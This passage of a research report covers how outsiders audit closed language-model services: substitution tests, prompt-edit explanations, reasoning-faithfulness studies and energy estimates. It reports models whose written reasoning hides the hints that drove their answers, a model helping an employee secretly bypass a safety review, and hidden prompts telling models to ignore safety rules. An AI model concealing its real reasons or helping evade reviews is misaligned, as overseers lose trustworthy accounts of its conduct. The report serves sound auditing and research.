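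The test could not reliably detect the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma, and the result for Llama was only slightly better than chance. It was much better at detecting hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety rules, with scores of 0.86 to 0.90. Because the test requires a local copy of the model, outsiders can use it to check companies that host open-weight models, but not GPT or Claude.

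### IRIS and its query budget

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, replaced the local copy with a trusted endpoint. Their method, IRIS, asks a model for random numbers or strings, such as 16 random bits. Language models are bad at randomness, and each favours certain digits and patterns. The auditor collects answers from the trusted endpoint and from likely substitutes, and trains a classifier to distinguish them. The auditor then sends the same request to the suspect service and counts the "tells", answers that look untypical of the genuine model.

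IRIS can also estimate in advance how many queries an audit needs. Suppose a provider sends a fraction ε of requests to a substitute, and each of the substitute's answers is a tell with probability q. One query then reveals the substitute with probability εq, and m queries all miss it with probability (1 − εq)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εqm). If the auditor accepts a probability δ of missing the substitute, she needs

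m = ln(1/δ)/(εq).

With 10% of traffic substituted, q = 0.42 and δ = 0.05, this is 2.996/0.042, or about 72 queries. The value of q comes from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open-weight model, which the researchers served at 4 bits in place of the 16-bit original. When they removed clues from the length and format of the answers, the number of queries needed rose to about 82. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, every answer from the 4-bit version revealed the substitution, so about 30 queries were enough. These figures may not hold for a large commercial model.

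The formula covers only missed substitutions, not false alarms. With the length clues removed, about 3% of the answers from a second, identical 16-bit model were also tells. At that rate, an auditor who raised an alarm at the first tell would falsely accuse an honest provider about 92% of the time over 82 queries. To keep false alarms at 5% over 72 queries, at most 0.07% of the genuine model's answers can be tells. Confirming a rate that low takes about 4,300 reference answers without a single tell, and a threshold that strict may also miss more of the substitute's answers.

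The auditor can instead compare the number of tells with the number she expects from an honest service. If the genuine model produces a tell on 3% of queries and the substitute on 37%, having the substitute answer 10% of queries raises the overall rate from 3% to 6.4%. She would need about 400 queries to detect this with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing the substitution.

Zhang and colleagues tested a counting rule on mixtures they made from the answers of 17 commercial endpoints. With 80 queries, they detected 30% substitution in 85% of audits, but 10% substitution in only 30% of them. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 model pairs, many of them closely related, that looked too hard to distinguish beforehand. The false alarm rate averaged 1.7% but reached 56% for one pair.

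A provider could also recognise requests for random bits and answer them with the genuine model. Disguising the request helps prevent this. When the researchers asked for the bits inside a made-up device log, a filter trained to spot bare strings of bits missed all the answers.

For a closed model, the trusted endpoint would normally be the developer's own service. IRIS can therefore help check whether a reseller passes requests on to OpenAI, but an outsider has no independent reference for checking OpenAI itself.

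### What a provider could supply

Providers could make most of this testing unnecessary, most easily by freezing a version and promising how long it will stay available. OpenAI lists each model as active, deprecated or shut down, and notifies affected customers before a shutdown. According to a vendor's blog post, Private DevOps' *The change, and the date that matters*, OpenAI announced on 11 June 2026 that it would remove six snapshots on 11 December. One is the GPT-5 snapshot of August 2025, which will have lasted 16 months. Requests for it will then return an error. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one developer asked which model the undated name "gpt-5-mini" would point to once its dated snapshot was gone. Microsoft keeps generally available models on its Azure service for at least 365 days from launch and gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring them. A study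 that starts late in that year may lose its model before anyone can repeat it.

A guarantee that a model version is frozen should cover more than the weights. Anthropic's faults arose in routing, server settings and a compiler, so a useful guarantee would also cover numerical precision, system prompts and serving software, and would include a public log of every change.

Providers could also prove which model they serve by running it in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that even the machine's operator can't secretly alter. The chip computes a hash of the software and the weights, a short code that changes if the files change. It signs the hash with a key that the user can trace to the chip's manufacturer. The user can then confirm that the weights are unchanged, without seeing them, by comparing the hash with the one the provider published earlier.

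Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Throughput fell by 15% with one request at a time but by only 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to commercial use. The user still has to trust the chip manufacturer, and the provider has to adopt the hardware and let others inspect the software that serves the model.

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the hardware, but they are far slower. Chauvin and colleagues note that one such method takes several minutes to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model.

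## Explaining a closed model from its inputs and outputs

The rental-contract test began with a suspicion about one clause, but often a researcher sees an odd answer to a long prompt and any of fifty sentences could be responsible. If the model version stays fixed, she can still look for the cause with queries alone, by running counterfactual experiments. She guesses at a cause, edits the prompt to test the guess, and counts how often the behaviour occurs before and after the edit.

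### The CHIVE procedure

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated this work with a procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). They ran it on open-weight models, but it only needs to send prompts and read answers, so it also suits closed ones. It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** Send the target model many prompts and collect 30 answers to each. Most of the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
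2. **Screen.** A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that decides whether an answer shows the behaviour. The question then stays the same, so that all later rates are comparable.
3. **Investigate.** An AI agent edits the prompt to test a possible cause and collects another 30 answers, and a separate model applies the yes-or-no question to each. In the thorough version, the agent runs 10 to 15 of these experiments, some of them on rival explanations.
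4. **Verify.** A model acting as judge checks that each edit changed what the agent intended, and scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the explanation. For their evaluation data, the researchers averaged five such scores and kept explanations that reached at least 8.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's answer gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30.

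The error rate fell from 86.7% to 3.3%, a difference of 83.3 percentage points. The standard error is √(0.867 × 0.133/30 + 0.033 × 0.967/30), or about 7 points, so the approximate 95% interval is 70 to 97 points. Newcombe's method, which is more accurate when a rate is close to 0% or 100%, gives 62 to 92 points. The names had a large effect by either calculation.

The agent's other edits narrowed the explanation down:

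| Version of the prompt | Answers with the error |
|---|---|
| Original names, max and min | 87% |
| Names a and b | 3% |
| Names a and min | 17% |
| Names max and offset | 7% |
| Names upper and lower | 57% |
| The function alone, without the rest of the script | 93% |
| A comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
| A request to look for bugs | 43% |

The rest of the script made no clear difference. Names that suggest the two ends of a range produced the error, mostly when both were present. The agent also rejected the idea that Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug, because the error persisted when the prompt asked for bugs. However, asking for bugs did halve the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong and use only the measured rates as ground truth.

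An investigation costs about $1 to $2 at Opus prices, including its share of the screening. This excludes the target model's answers, which the researchers generated on their own servers but would have to pay for with a closed model. Ten to 15 experiments plus the original prompt require 330 to 480 answers. If each answer uses 1,000 input and 500 output tokens and the target costs as much as Opus ($5 and $25 per million), that adds roughly $6 to $8. A researcher who already knows which behaviour she wants to explain can skip the first two steps.

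### Removing parts of the input

CHIVE depends on the agent guessing the right cause. Attribution methods instead score every part of the prompt. The simplest, leave-one-out, removes each part in turn and measures the result, such as the percentage of "yes" answers. A part's score is the result with the whole prompt minus the result without that part.

The randomNum results show how this can mislead. If replacing a name with a neutral one counts as removing it, leave-one-out gives "max" a score of 87 − 17 = 70 points and "min" a score of 87 − 7 = 80. The scores add up to 150, but replacing both names lowers the error rate by only 84 points, because the two names produce the error together and leave-one-out counts their joint effect twice.

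Leave-one-out can also miss two parts that duplicate each other, like the two inflation clauses mentioned earlier. Take an invented prompt with three parts: an inflation clause (A), an annex that repeats the clause (B), and a letter in which the landlord announces a rise (C). The question itself is always present. Suppose the assistant says the landlord may raise the rent in these percentages of its answers:

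| Parts included | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| A | 70% |
| B | 70% |
| C | 20% |
| A and B | 70% |
| A and C | 80% |
| B and C | 80% |
| A, B and C | 80% |

Removing either A or B from the full prompt changes nothing, because the other remains. Removing C lowers the result by 10 points. Leave-one-out testing therefore shows only the letter, C, as an influence, though either copy of the clause adds 60 points on its own.

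The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this by averaging a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, apply it to language models. For part i of a prompt with n parts,

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other parts, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of parts in S. With three parts, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when it has one part and 1/3 when it has two.

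A contributes 60 points when added to nothing, 0 when added to B, 60 when added to C, and 0 when added to both. Its Shapley value is 60/3 + 0/6 + 60/6 + 0/3 = 30. B also gets 30 by symmetry. C adds 10 points in every case, so it gets 10. The values sum to 70, the full difference between 10% and 80%. The same calculation on the randomNum rates gives 37 points for "max" and 47 for "min", which sum to the correct 84.

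The drawback is that the number of queries doubles with each added part. Each part can be included or left out, so n parts have 2ⁿ combinations. With 30 answers for each combination, three parts require 240 answers, ten parts require 30,720 and twenty parts require about 31 million. Leave-one-out needs only n + 1 versions of the prompt, or 630 answers for twenty parts.

The count of 2ⁿ also depends on measuring each combination once and reusing the result. Naudot and colleagues show that if the researcher instead draws new answers each time a combination appears in the formula, she needs many more queries, and random variation can stop the scores from adding up to the total.

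For long prompts, researchers estimate the scores from a sample of combinations. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) hides random sets of words or sentences, runs the model on the rest, and fits decision trees that predict the model's output from which parts remain. It then extracts the influential combinations from the trees. This works because influential groups of parts usually contain smaller groups that also matter. An earlier method needed about 20,000 runs for a prompt of 100 parts, and ProxySPEX gave equally faithful explanations with about a tenth as many. It also predicted the models' outputs better than a method that adds up separate scores for each part. But Butler and colleagues measured numerical scores from models they ran themselves. A service that returns only text gives a noisier signal, so the method would need more queries.

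A researcher who removes part of a prompt also has to decide what to put in its place. Deleting a sentence can leave a prompt that no user would write, and the gap itself may change the model's output. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) applies Shapley values to four pieces of price information in a prompt. It avoids leaving a gap by replacing a figure with its average, so the score measures the effect of that particular figure rather than the effect of mentioning prices at all.

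### The model's own account of its reasons

Asking the model why it gave an answer takes one query, and some services also show the reasoning it wrote before answering. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reports what drove the answer. To test this, they ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the hint changes the answer to B, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

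In 2025, Chen and colleagues (not the group that ran the prime-number test) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hints. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so not all newer models have rates as low as those found in 2025. The rates also depend on how the reasoning is graded. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

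A model's answer reveals much less about what influenced it than the reasoning does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, only the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and in 11.8% neither the reasoning nor the answer did. Someone who saw only the answers would therefore have found no acknowledgment of the hint in 67% of cases. Customers of closed models that hide their reasoning also see only the answers, though the rate for those models may differ.

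The source of the influence matters too. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models clues to a user's preferences, such as her politics. Some clues were in her message and others in tool results, such as her emails. On every model, answers that followed the preference without any stated decision to do so were 3 to 21 percentage points more common when the clue came from a tool. Instructing the models to name their sources narrowed this gap on seven models and widened it on four.

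Closed models differ in what their reasoning leaves out. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined cases where models had to stay faithful to a source document. Claude's reasoning often described the source as misinformation before its answer departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure without mentioning that it was overriding the content.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. As the researchers drew more samples of reasoning, mentions of a professor's hint rose sharply, which suggests that the hint influenced the model even when a single sample omitted it. Mentions of hints in metadata barely rose. The evidence is weak because only 36% of the mentions flagged by the detection model were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. An incomplete account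 can also hide the cause of an answer from a researcher who reads only one transcript, just as a false account can.

Another way to test an explanation is to check whether it helps someone predict the model's other answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models this way, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer about a similar patient, with and without seeing the explanation. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. They also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer.

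But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one question, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit for the unusual behaviours that CHIVE collects. Explanations from two untrained Qwen models didn't help other models predict which edits would change the behaviour. The difference may come from the tasks, since Mayne and colleagues mostly used short descriptions with a few clear features. In one of Karvonen's cases, Qwen3-8B always chose *Phineas and Ferb* when asked to pick two shows from a list of 14, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. But moving the show from the top of the list to the bottom reduced the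 picks from 30 of 30 to 4 of 30.

A model's explanation of its own answer is therefore most useful as a source of hypotheses to test. If an assistant writes that it relied on the inflation clause, the researcher can remove that clause from the prompt and count how often the answer changes. She should ask for the explanation several times, because self-explanations can vary from run to run (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026).

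### Open-weight models as stand-ins

Thousands of queries to a closed model can be expensive. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* that explaining GPT-4o's answers to 50 prompts, with 1,000 edited versions of each, would cost more than $100. A researcher can run the same edited prompts far more cheaply on an open-weight model on her own machine, and she can also examine that model's internal workings. But the resulting explanation applies to the closed model only if both models respond to the edits in the same way.

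*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared how 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, answered yes-or-no questions about short passages and how their answers changed when the researchers removed one sentence at a time. They measured each answer as the log-probability of one option minus that of the other. They then calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line fit to another model's values explains. For the typical pair of models, r² was 0.72 for the answers but only 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences. For the effects of removing single words, it was 0.17.

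Models agreed more on answers than on the effects of edits, partly because two competent models both favour "yes" when the correct answer is "yes". Among questions with the same correct answer, this gap nearly disappeared. Agreement on the effects of edits was still far from complete, and much lower than agreement between repeated runs of the same model (at least 0.91).

Models with similar internals didn't necessarily have similar reasons for their answers either. The open-weight models had very similar attention patterns, which show which parts of the input a network draws on at each step, but these patterns predicted almost nothing about which sentences changed the answer.

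A stand-in model works better on some prompts than on others. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where one sentence supported the answer most strongly, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing by word overlap and 29% for chance. On the other prompts, Qwen was right 47% of the time. The experiment left out Claude and GPT-5 because they return no log-probabilities.

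Liu and colleagues report better results with a method that first tests the cheap stand-in model. On up to 50 inputs, they compare its explanations with explanations made by querying the expensive model directly. They accept the cheap model if its explanations predict the expensive model's responses to edited inputs at least 90% as well as the direct explanations do, with 99% confidence. They then use it only on inputs where both models give the same answer, and query the expensive model for the rest. This cut the cost of explaining GPT-4o by up to 88%.

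The two results are compatible because they measure different things. If most edits leave the answer unchanged, an explanation can predict the responses well without identifying the sentence that matters most. A researcher should therefore test the kind of claim she wants to make:

1. Choose prompts from the task she is studying.
2. Use the open-weight model to predict which edits will change the closed model's behaviour and which won't.
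3. Run a random selection of both kinds on the closed model.
4. Compare the stand-in's accuracy with a simple rule, such as picking the sentence that shares most words with the question.

If the stand-in predicts 34 of 40 edits correctly, its accuracy is 85%, with an approximate 95% interval of 74% to 96%. If a simple rule scored 80% on the same edits, there would be little reason to prefer the stand-in. The result applies only to that task and that version of the closed model.

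### What the experiments establish

Query experiments can measure how much a particular edit to a given prompt changes the rate of a behaviour in one model version with fixed settings. Anyone with access to the same version can repeat the experiment to check the result. To support a broader claim, such as that Gemma generally misreads functions with parameters called max and min, a researcher would have to test more prompts with other functions.

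The experiments don't reveal the internal computation. Gemma may retrieve a memorized description of similar functions, or it may work out the correct range and lose it at a later step. Either process could produce the error with max and min but not with a and b. Gemma usually traced the arithmetic correctly before it misstated the range. That is a clue to which explanation is right, but a model's written steps may not match its internal computation.

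The experiments also do not identify what in training caused the error. Gemma's training data may contain many random-number functions in which max really is the upper limit. That would explain the error, but editing the prompt cannot test it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore define an explanation as a claim about behaviour and exclude the internal computation and the training data.

### Common errors

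Deleting a paragraph from a prompt removes its content, shortens the prompt and moves everything after it, so any of these could be the cause if the answer changes. To separate these effects, the researcher can replace the paragraph with neutral text of the same length and, in a separate test, move it without changing its wording. Automated edits also need checking. Karvonen and colleagues found that edits to long prompts sometimes made accidental changes, and their filter for edits that changed more than one thing removed about 10% of the claims.

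**Collecting too few answers.** Suppose a behaviour appears in four of five answers before an edit and two of five after it. The difference is 40 points, but the approximate 95% interval runs from −15 to 95. With 30 answers per version, the margin of error can still reach 25 points either way, and reducing it to 10 can take about 190 answers per version. When a researcher tests many edits, the largest measured effect is probably partly due to luck, so she should test that edit again with fresh answers before reporting its size.

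**An outsider may credit the model with what a filter or hidden instruction did.** Editing prompts doesn't remove this credit assignment problem. In one of Karvonen's cases, a model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review, and experiments traced this to a line in the system prompt that told it to be "direct, honest, and bold". An outsider who couldn't see that line might have attributed the behavior to the network. If deleting one word from a question ends a refusal, the word may have triggered a filter separate from the model. A researcher who writes her own system prompt removes only some of the hidden text. Unless the provider discloses its remaining instructions and filters or lets her switch them off, she should report the result as a finding about the service.

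## Estimating energy use and speed from outside

Outsiders can also use the queries in a counterfactual experiment to measure a service's speed, because they can see how many tokens the model processed and how long each query took. They can't measure its energy use, because only the provider has the power readings, but they can estimate it by making assumptions about the model and the machines. Researchers mainly do this by scaling a published figure, modeling the hardware, or matching response times to those of a copy of the model on their own machines. Estimates for the same request can differ by a factor of eight.

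### Prefill, decode and batch size

A model answers in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole input and stores intermediate results for every token. In decode, it produces the output one token at a time and uses the stored results at each step.

Prefill handles many tokens in parallel and keeps the chips busy with arithmetic. In most models, the network compares each token with all the earlier ones, so this part of the work grows with the square of the input length. An input of 100,000 tokens has about 5 billion pairs of tokens to compare, and one of 200,000 tokens has about 20 billion.

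Decode is limited mainly by memory. To produce one token, the chip has to read the weights the model uses, about 16 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. If the chip processes 16 requests together, it can read the weights once for all 16, so the energy per request falls. But a larger batch can make each customer wait longer. Google says faster hardware and models let it use larger, more efficient batches while still meeting its targets for response time.

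A model's energy use per token varies with prompt length, numerical precision, batching, reuse of stored results and hardware, according to *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026).

If a service streams its answer, an outsider can time the two phases separately. The wait for the first token includes network delay, any queue and prefill, while the pace of the remaining tokens reflects decode. For Claude Opus 4.5, Boavizta's *EcoLogitsGenAIExternalAPI* lists 1.59 seconds to the first token and then 34.1 tokens per second, so a 500-token answer would take about 16 seconds. These timings measure speed but not hardware use, since a provider could reach the same speed with few chips or many.

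### Scaling from a published figure

The simplest method needs only a token count and a guess at the model's size. Pachot and Petit (2026), in *Transparent Screening for LLM Inference and Training Impacts*, start from Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) for a median text prompt in its Gemini apps. Their central estimate for another model is

E = 0.24 × (P/180)^0.95 × (V/1990)^0.92, with V = I + 1.8·O.

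I and O are the numbers of input and output tokens. P is the number of active parameters (the weights the model uses for each token) in billions, adjusted for features such as the maximum input length. The formula assumes 180 billion for Gemini. The value 1990 is V for a standard request with 1,000 input and 550 output tokens.

Only the 0.24 comes from a measurement. Pachot and Petit acknowledge that they chose the exponents and the output weight of 1.8 themselves. All the estimates also depend on the guess about Gemini's size, and would rise by 93% if the true value were 90 billion.

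The target model's size is just as uncertain. The formula gives 2.99 Wh per standard request for Claude Opus 4.1, which implies an adjusted size of about 2,560 billion active parameters. EcoLogits, a tool described below, assumes that the later Claude Opus 4.5 has 670 billion parameters in total, of which 134 billion are active. Another 2026 estimate put Claude Opus 4.6 at 5.3 trillion parameters in total, but the LessWrong post *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* disputes the method behind it.

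Pachot and Petit argue that refusing to estimate would leave only claims with no stated assumptions. That is a fair reason to use a rough figure for planning. But the formula can't show that one provider serves its models more efficiently than another, because none of its inputs are measured from the service. Two closed models with the same assumed size and features get the same estimate even if one runs on machines that are half idle.

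### Modelling the hardware

*EcoLogits* (Rincé and Banse, 2025) describes an open-source tool that estimates energy use. The tool adds the energy used by the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model to that used by the rest of the server, then multiplies the sum by the data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of all the power entering the building to the power its computers use. It also estimates the environmental impact of making the hardware.

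Haverford College's *Methodology* applies the EcoLogits equations to ChatGPT and Google's AI search. It assumes that ChatGPT has 900 billion parameters, 300 billion of them active, and that the hardware processes requests in batches of 64. The estimated GPU energy depends on the number of output tokens, the number of active parameters and the batch size B. The part that grows with model size is multiplied by e^(−0.0112·B), which is 0.49 for a batch of 64 and 0.99 for a single request. If the provider actually ran requests one at a time, this part of the estimate would be about half what it should be.

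Rincé and Banse acknowledge that they have to make "educated guesses" about the size and hardware of closed models. According to RESET's *Ecologits Estimates Resource Consumption of Language Models*, the team extrapolates from open models, whose energy per token rises in line with their parameter count, and also uses leaks and estimates of development costs. The calculator now shows minimum and maximum values. EcoLogits' *Supplemental material*, the team's spreadsheet of assumed architectures, warns that the data might be inaccurate.

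The GPU equation also leaves out the length of the input, so it gives the same GPU energy estimate for a two-line question and a 300-page file if the answers are equally long. The omission matters little for the tenant's short question, but a lot for a software agent that sends its files and earlier steps back to the model with each request.

Calculated estimates of energy use can be fairly close when researchers know the model's size and hardware. Vartziotis and colleagues' estimates for four open models, each with 500 input and 500 output tokens, differed from measurements by 5% to 27%. But the measurements came from *From Prompts to Power* (2025), which they had also used to calibrate their formula, so the comparison partly tests how well the formula fits its own data. They estimated 0.17 Wh for both a 70-billion-parameter model and a 72-billion-parameter model, although the measured values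 were 0.18 and 0.23 Wh.

In *Breaking the ICE*, Sikand, Mehra and colleagues (2025) built an earlier tool from published timings. Its energy estimates for open models were off by about 15% on average. It assumed one request at a time and fewer than 10,000 tokens, but they warned that popular services may batch requests and accept much longer inputs.

### Matching response times to a local copy

The third method replaces some of the guesses with measurements. Krupp, Banwari and colleagues (2026) reasoned in *This Is Taking Too Long* that a fully occupied GPU draws roughly constant power. If a researcher finds a local GPU that runs the same model as fast as the commercial service, she can estimate the energy used per response by multiplying the local GPU's power by the service's response time.

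They tried this with two small Mistral models whose weights are public, with 7 billion and 12 billion parameters. They ran 100 prompts ten times through Mistral's API and on each of six types of Nvidia GPU. For the smaller model, the API finished the prompts in less than half the time the fastest local GPU took, but generated only about a third as many tokens. It was somewhat slower per token, at about 6.5 milliseconds compared with 4.8 on the GPU. They therefore compared times per token, and chose a 400-watt version of Nvidia's H100 as a representative match for both models.

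Even for the same hardware, Krupp and colleagues' energy estimate depended on how they determined its power. For the 7-billion-parameter model on the free API, they estimated about 101 Wh for the whole set of prompts using locally measured power, but 62 Wh when they assumed that the GPU ran at 90% of its rated power. The higher figure implies an average draw of about 585 watts from a card rated at 400. They attribute the gap to extra losses on this type of card, but a difference that large needs checking before anyone relies on the higher figure.

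Their local results also show that a faster run can use more energy. The 700-watt H100 finished the 7-billion-parameter model's prompts in 1,662 seconds and used 350 Wh. The 400-watt version took 1,820 seconds and used 296 Wh.

### The November study

In a larger study, *The Real Cost of Context*, Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026) modeled how response time changed with input and output length. They used Mistral-Small-2603, which has 119 billion parameters but uses 6 billion for each token. They tested 20 input lengths, from 10,000 to 200,000 tokens, with four output lengths, from 500 to 2,000 tokens, and repeated each of the 80 combinations 80 times. Most earlier studies had used inputs of a few thousand tokens or fewer.

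They ran the tests through Mistral's API and in 15 local configurations, which combined three hardware setups (two H200 GPUs, four H200s or four H100s) with five batch sizes (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16). Each prompt began with a random number so that the server could not reuse stored results from an earlier prompt. The researchers added filler sentences to bring the input to the required length and limited the output tokens to stop the answer at the right point. On the local machines, they recorded GPU power throughout each request and added it up over time to calculate the energy used. For the API, they pinged the server every second and subtracted the network delay from the response time.

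They then fitted the same formula to the API times, the local times and the local energy measurements:

y = b₀ + b₁·I + b₂·I² + b₃·O + b₄·I·O.

Here y is time or energy, b₀ is a fixed overhead, and the next two terms cover processing the input. The b₃ term is the base amount of time or energy for producing the output tokens, and the b₄ term adds the extra amount needed to produce each one after a long input.

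To choose a match, the researchers set the overhead to zero and calculated the typical difference (the root mean square) between the API's predicted times and those of each local configuration. Two H200s with batch size 1 came closest, with a difference of 1.87 seconds, or about 12% of the API's average predicted time. Four H100s with batch size 1 came next at 3.37 seconds, and two H200s with batch size 2 differed by 4.97 seconds.

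The energy formula for the closest match gives the following result for a request with 100,000 input and 1,000 output tokens:

0.0766 + 3.47×10⁻⁶ × 100,000 + 9.97×10⁻¹¹ × 100,000² + 5.67×10⁻⁴ × 1,000 + 8.59×10⁻⁹ × 100,000 × 1,000 = 2.85 Wh.

The table shows the contribution of each term to time and energy.

| Term | API time (s) | Matched local time (s) | Matched local energy (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
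| Fixed overhead, b₀ | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.077 |
| Input, b₁·I | 1.81 | 0.74 | 0.347 |
| Input squared, b₂·I² | 2.70 | 2.65 | 0.997 |
| Output, b₃·O | 6.71 | 3.94 | 0.567 |
| Input × output, b₄·I·O | 1.23 | 3.57 | 0.859 |
| Total | 12.5 | 11.2 | 2.85 |

Without the three terms that contain I, the energy estimate falls to 0.64 Wh, less than a quarter of the full figure. Processing the input accounts for 1.34 Wh of the difference. The other 0.86 Wh is the extra energy needed to produce the output after such a long input.

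The 0.64 Wh figure comes from deleting terms, so it exaggerates the error of a method that ignores input length from the start. A formula without I, fitted to the same measurements, would give roughly the average over all input lengths, which is too high for short inputs and too low for long ones. Krupp and colleagues found that even a formula with a linear input term gave values below the measurements beyond about 150,000 tokens.

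### Similar timing, different energy

The study gives good evidence that long inputs use substantial energy on the machines the researchers measured. Its estimate for Mistral's own service is much weaker, because nobody has compared it with Mistral's power readings. The formulas explain more than 99% of the variation in the local energy measurements, but that fit does not show how much power Mistral's machines draw.

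The main reason to doubt the match is its batch size. A commercial service normally processes many requests together, and may use more GPUs to keep responses fast. In the earlier example, each request in a batch of 6 used about eight times as much energy as one in a batch of 60, but response times would not have revealed this because both batches took ten seconds.

The local machine that most closely matches the API also differs from it in ways that partly cancel out at 100,000 input tokens. With 10,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, the formulas predict 7.1 seconds for the API and 4.7 for the local machine. The local machine produces output faster after short inputs but slows down more as the input grows. This suggests that Mistral's hardware or software works differently, and Krupp and colleagues acknowledge that none of their configurations matched the API exactly. They also ran the local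 model at 16-bit precision, and Mistral may use a different one.

For the same request, the scaling formula gives about 0.35 Wh, an eighth of 2.85, assuming 6 billion active parameters and no adjustments for the model's features. Google's 0.24 Wh includes idle machines and data-centre overhead, while Krupp and colleagues measured only GPUs, so including the missing parts would widen the gap with Google's figure. The formula's low exponent gives 0.38 Wh and its high exponent gives 0.35 Wh. A larger exponent lowers the estimate for a small model but raises it for a long input, and here the two effects nearly cancel. The feature adjustments could widen this range, which would otherwise badly understate the uncertainty.

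The methods disagree partly because they weigh input and output tokens differently. Pachot and Petit count an output token as 1.8 input tokens. Johnson (2026), in *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference*, counts it as 4, with an average error of about 40% in preliminary tests on one open model. The simplified formula of Vartziotis and colleagues instead assigns an input token 1.2 to 4 times as much energy as an output token. In the matched run, an output token after 100,000 input tokens used about 106 times as much energy as the average input token. Batch size probably explains part of this spread, because a request that runs alone accounts for all the energy used to read the model's weights at each decode step.

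The matching method is even harder to apply to fully closed models. The researchers could run Mistral-Small-2603 on machines they controlled because its weights are public, but for GPT or Claude, a researcher would have to match the timings to a different model. A large model on many GPUs can respond as fast as a small one on two, so the researcher would have to guess the model's size as well as the hardware and batch size. Krupp and colleagues suggest that their approach can produce estimates for fully closed models, but they tested it only on a model they could run themselves.

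### Hidden tokens, caching and delays

Errors in the token counts or times carry over to the energy estimate, whichever method the researcher uses.

Researchers who count only visible tokens can greatly underestimate the energy used by a model with hidden reasoning. Suppose a model receives 10,000 input tokens, writes 1,500 hidden tokens and shows an answer of 500 tokens. The November energy formula gives 1.43 Wh for all 2,000 output tokens but only 0.45 Wh for the visible 500. Using the billed count avoids this error because it includes the hidden tokens.

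An estimate that ignores caching can be too high. If many requests begin with the same text, the provider can store the results of prefill and reuse them. With the 100,000-token input fully cached, the November formula's estimate would fall from 2.85 to about 1.50 Wh. It would not fall further because the model must still read the stored results to produce the output. Krupp and colleagues prevented caching, so their estimates suit new documents better than long conversations in which most of the input repeats. Where an API reports how many input tokens came from the cache, the researcher should save that number with each answer.

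If a provider routes requests for one model name to several models or types of hardware, the measured response times can mix them together. Two separate clusters of response times can indicate this, though a busy period can also produce them. The version checks described earlier help detect such mixing, and the researcher should estimate energy separately for each suspected version.

Network delay and queues increase response time without making the GPUs do more work. A ping measures the network delay but not the time spent in the provider's queue. Half a second of waiting adds only 4% to a 12.5-second response time but doubles a half-second one. Krupp and colleagues used long requests partly for this reason. They also removed unusually slow or fast responses, so their API formula describes normal conditions better than the busiest hours.

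### Checking billed but invisible tokens

The billed token count is usually the best evidence of hidden reasoning, but the provider calculates it and earns money from it. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) defines token inflation as adding hidden tokens to raise the bill without necessarily improving the answer. A provider could report tokens the model never produced, or make the model write useless ones. The customer would overpay in both cases, but only the invented tokens would make an energy estimate too high, because useless tokens still use electricity.

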